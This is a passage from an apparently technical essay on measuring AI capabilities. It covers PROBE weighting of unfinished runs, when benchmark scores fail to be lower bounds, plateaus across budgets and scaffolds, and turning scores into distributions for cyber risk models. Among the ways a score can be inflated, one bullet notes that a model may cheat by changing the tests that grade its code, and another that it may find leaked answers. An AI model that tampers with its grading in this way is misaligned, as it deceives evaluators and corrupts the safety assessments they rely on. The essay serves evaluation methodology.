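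Without the weighting, counting every stopped run as a wrong prediction would make the limits too long, and ignoring stopped runs would make them too short. In tests on software repairs, medical document searches and instruction following, the uncorrected predictions were right less often than the 90% target. A simpler weighting method was right more often than the target because its limits were longer than necessary. PROBE came closer to 90% with shorter limits.

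An evaluator could use the same idea to estimate how many more runs would succeed with a larger token budget. Suppose a test has 500 runs with 5 million tokens each, and the evaluator picks 50 at random and continues those that haven't succeeded to 50 million. If four of the 50 succeed late, about 8% of all runs would have succeeded late, with a standard error of about 4 points. This would use at most 90% more tokens than the original test, while giving every run the larger budget could use ten times as many. The choice has to be random, because picking runs that look promising would inflate the estimate.

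Weighting doesn't help if every run stops at the same limit, because no run had any chance of continuing past it. PROBE's guarantee also applies on average across tasks, not to the hardest ones, and it assumes that the program checking for success is always right.

### When a score is not a lower bound

Both the censored and the one-sided model give zero probability to any ability below the score. That is wrong whenever something has pushed the score up:

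- The model may have memorised the answers or found them during the test. Suppose the 30% in the worked example was 30 of 100 tasks, and an audit finds leaked answers to 10 of those 30. Dropping them leaves 20 of 90, or 22%, and the chance of exceeding the threshold falls from 11% to 4%. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), which tests whether agents can build cheap software to do a task for them, routes their internet access through a proxy so that the experimenters can control and track what they use.
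- The model may cheat, for instance by changing the tests that grade its code. The score then partly measures skill at fooling the grader, which may be worrying in itself but isn't the ability the test was meant to measure.
- The model may guess. On questions with four options, a model that knows 7% of the answers and guesses the rest will score 30%.
- The grader may make mistakes. If it wrongly accepts 5% of bad answers, and its errors are independent, a model with no ability at all would pass 40% of tasks when any one of ten attempts counts.
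- The test may give feedback that a real user wouldn't have. On Humanity's Last Exam, McFadyen and colleagues found that repeated submissions added 25 points when the model learned whether each answer was correct, and 9 points when it didn't.

McFadyen and colleagues required two successes before counting a task as within reach, which guards against lucky successes. If each of five runs has a 2% chance of a lucky success, the model will solve a task at least once about 10% of the time, but at least twice only about 0.4% of the time. The rule doesn't guard against memorised answers or a grader that makes the same mistake every time, because those successes repeat.

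Feedback differs from the other problems because the score can still be a valid lower bound for users who get that feedback, as hackers often do. The developer has to decide which users' results the score should bound.

Even a valid score gives a lower bound on ability only for tasks like those in the test. Barnett and Thiergart stress that a model might do better in the real world, where it can use approaches the testers didn't consider. It might also do worse if real targets have defenders and the test targets didn't.

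An evaluator can add a term to the equation to account for scores that may be too high, but auditing the runs is usually better. Leaked answers and grading errors leave traces in the transcripts, but transcripts don't show how much a better scaffold that nobody has written would have raised the score. After removing the inflated successes, the evaluator can apply the one-sided model to the remaining results.

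### What a plateau rules out

A plateau in the success curve weakens the case for treating unfinished runs as censored. If doubling the budget produces almost no new successes, most of the remaining runs probably belong to the share q that would never succeed, which makes them close to ordinary failures. AISI is working on what it calls minimum informative budgets, which it would set by checking whether the difficulty of the hardest tasks a model can solve levels off as the budget grows.

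One model's plateau is weak evidence that another model will plateau too. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), which reports a joint testing exercise, found that much larger token budgets made a negligible difference to one model's success on the Cybench hacking tasks. Nearly all of the tested models' successes came within 2.5 million tokens. DeepSeek v4 Flash, however, gained 10 points on the same benchmark from a larger spending limit.

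Evaluators should look for a plateau in scores by comparing the same runs at different limits, as Kassianik and colleagues recommend. Comparing expensive runs with cheap ones can mislead, because hard tasks use more tokens and fail more often. In the team's tests of agents that investigate past attacks, more expensive runs didn't necessarily score higher, and Claude Opus 4.8 got the best result at a relatively low cost.

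A plateau also applies only to the setup that produced it. *Long-Horizon Analog Design Bench* (2026) tested agents on 50 circuit design tasks, using one model at five levels of reasoning effort. At the three lower levels, the pass rate didn't change between two hours and six. At the lowest level, in every run that was still unsuccessful after six hours, the agent last changed the circuit within the first hour. An evaluator who saw only the results from those three levels might have concluded that the model had reached its limit.

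But the model's score at the weakest effort setting stayed at 8%, while its score at maximum effort rose from 72% after two hours to 82% after six. The difference between 8% and 82% is 4.0 in log-odds, slightly more than Project Naptime's gain on buffer overflows, and the evaluator could have achieved it by changing one setting. The flat curve correctly showed that more time wouldn't help the low-effort runs, but it didn't show how much raising the effort setting would help.

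The choice of scaffold mattered less when the model had more time. With one model at maximum effort, scores across five scaffolds ranged from 56% to 72% after two hours, but only from 80% to 86% after six. Part of the gap between scaffolds at a small time budget may therefore be a difference in speed, which shrinks with more time. An evaluator who adds the full gain from a better scaffold to the full gain from a larger budget would count some of the improvement twice.

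In the one-sided model, a plateau justifies a smaller σ because it removes the part of the shortfall that comes from the budget. Lowering σ from 0.8 to 0.5 would reduce the chance that the model in the worked example exceeds the threshold from 11% to 1%. The developer should lower σ only after trying higher effort settings and at least one other good scaffold. McFadyen and colleagues similarly warn against treating their own flat curves as limits on the models, and attribute them to their protocol.

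### What a risk model should take in

A quantitative risk model estimates how much harm an AI system might cause, for example in dollars of damage per year. Its input should be a probability distribution over the AI system's ability, because harm can rise much faster than ability.

Suppose a model that could reach less than 40% on the hacking tasks would cause $10 million of expected damage a year, one between 40% and 60% would cause $100 million, and one above 60% would cause $1 billion. The worked example, with its half-normal shortfall, gives these results:

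| Ability | Probability | Damage if true | Contribution to expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 40% | 41% | $10 million | $4 million |
| 40% to 60% | 49% | $100 million | $49 million |
| Above 60% | 11% | $1 billion | $108 million |

The expected damage is about $161 million, 16 times the $10 million estimate based on the 30% score alone. Two thirds of it comes from the 11% chance that the model is above the threshold. Treating the score purely as a censored lower bound would give about $580 million.

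The distribution matters even more when an attack has several steps that depend on the same ability. Suppose an attack has three steps and a model is equally likely to be weak, with a 20% chance of success at each step, or strong, with an 80% chance. The whole attack then has a (0.2³ + 0.8³)/2, or 26%, chance of success, because the model is either weak at every step or strong at every step. Using the average chance of 50% for each step would give only 12.5%.

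The most detailed published models come from SaferAI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine, covering attacks from invoice fraud to espionage by states. Each is a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked quantities in which the probability distribution of each quantity depends on those that feed into it. Benchmark results feed into the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success at each step, and the damage.

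The benchmark node in Murray and colleagues' design can hold either a fixed result or, as this section recommends, a distribution that reflects uncertainty about the AI's ability. Their published results used fixed values. For the best AI then available, they used 55% on Cybench, from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 12.5% on BountyBench, a set of real software flaws taken from programs that pay people to report them. The only other AI setting was a hypothetical system that had mastered both benchmarks.

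The risk models still contain a lot of uncertainty, but it is about what an AI with known abilities would do in the world. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes how experts supply the numbers. An expert considers a hypothetical AI whose hardest solvable task is known, and gives a best guess and a plausible range for, say, its effect on the chance of breaking into a network. Because the AI's ability is given, the expert has no reason to allow for a real AI being more capable than its score indicates.

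Converting a score into a hardest solvable task introduces errors in both directions. For BountyBench, the SaferAI team ranks the tasks by difficulty, adds up the ranks of those the AI solved, and finds how many of the easiest tasks have ranks that add up to just below that total. This can understate the AI's ability. If an AI solved tasks 1, 3, 5 and 7, its total is 16. The ranks of the first five tasks add up to 15, so the team models the AI as able to solve tasks only up to the fifth, although it has already solved the seventh. The conversion can also overstate the AI's reliability, because the experts are told to imagine an AI that solves its hardest task more than nine times in ten, while a benchmark result may rest on a single success.

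Replacing the fixed result with a distribution would take little work, because the experts have already given estimates for about five levels of ability. The simulation would first draw a level of ability, then use the experts' estimates for it. With the earlier prior for hacking tasks, the 55% on Cybench would become a distribution with a median of 64% and a 90th percentile of 83%. The 12.5% on BountyBench would become one with a median of 17% and a 90th percentile of 37%. The change might matter more on BountyBench, where the experts' estimates of risk rose more steeply with task difficulty.

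Murray and colleagues give an example of a claim their method should support: if a model scores above a certain level, expected annual damage will exceed $1 billion with 90% confidence. A fixed score is good enough for that claim, because the damage would only be larger if the model turned out to be more able. But a developer who wants to release a model needs to claim that damage will stay below some amount, which requires a distribution for the shortfall. The SaferAI team advises against using its current figures for decisions in any case.

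Other proposals come closer to accepting a distribution as an input, though none of them estimates the shortfall. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, Berkeley, also recommend Bayesian networks for setting limits on cyber risk. They criticise companies for relying on capability benchmarks alone, and want evaluations to inform the probabilities in a network that can be updated as evidence arrives. *CENTRY* (2026) goes further and continually infers hidden levels of risk from how a system behaves in use. This could detect a better scaffold once people were using it, but that would be too late to inform the decision about release.

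*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) comes from a different field but represents each of an agent's abilities in the right form, as a full distribution. It carries the uncertainty through to its estimate of whether the agent suits a job. The distributions account for uncertainty from having too few test questions, but an evaluator would still have to add the shortfall from a poor test setup. Asking more questions in the same setup would narrow the distribution without correcting the underestimate.

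The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it, and there is no consensus on what it would be, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds little guidance on how evaluation results should enter a risk model. Requiring developers to submit a distribution, and the level of effort and date it assumes, would fill part of this gap. Whenever someone published a better scaffold, the developer could retest the model, replace the old score and recalculate the risk.
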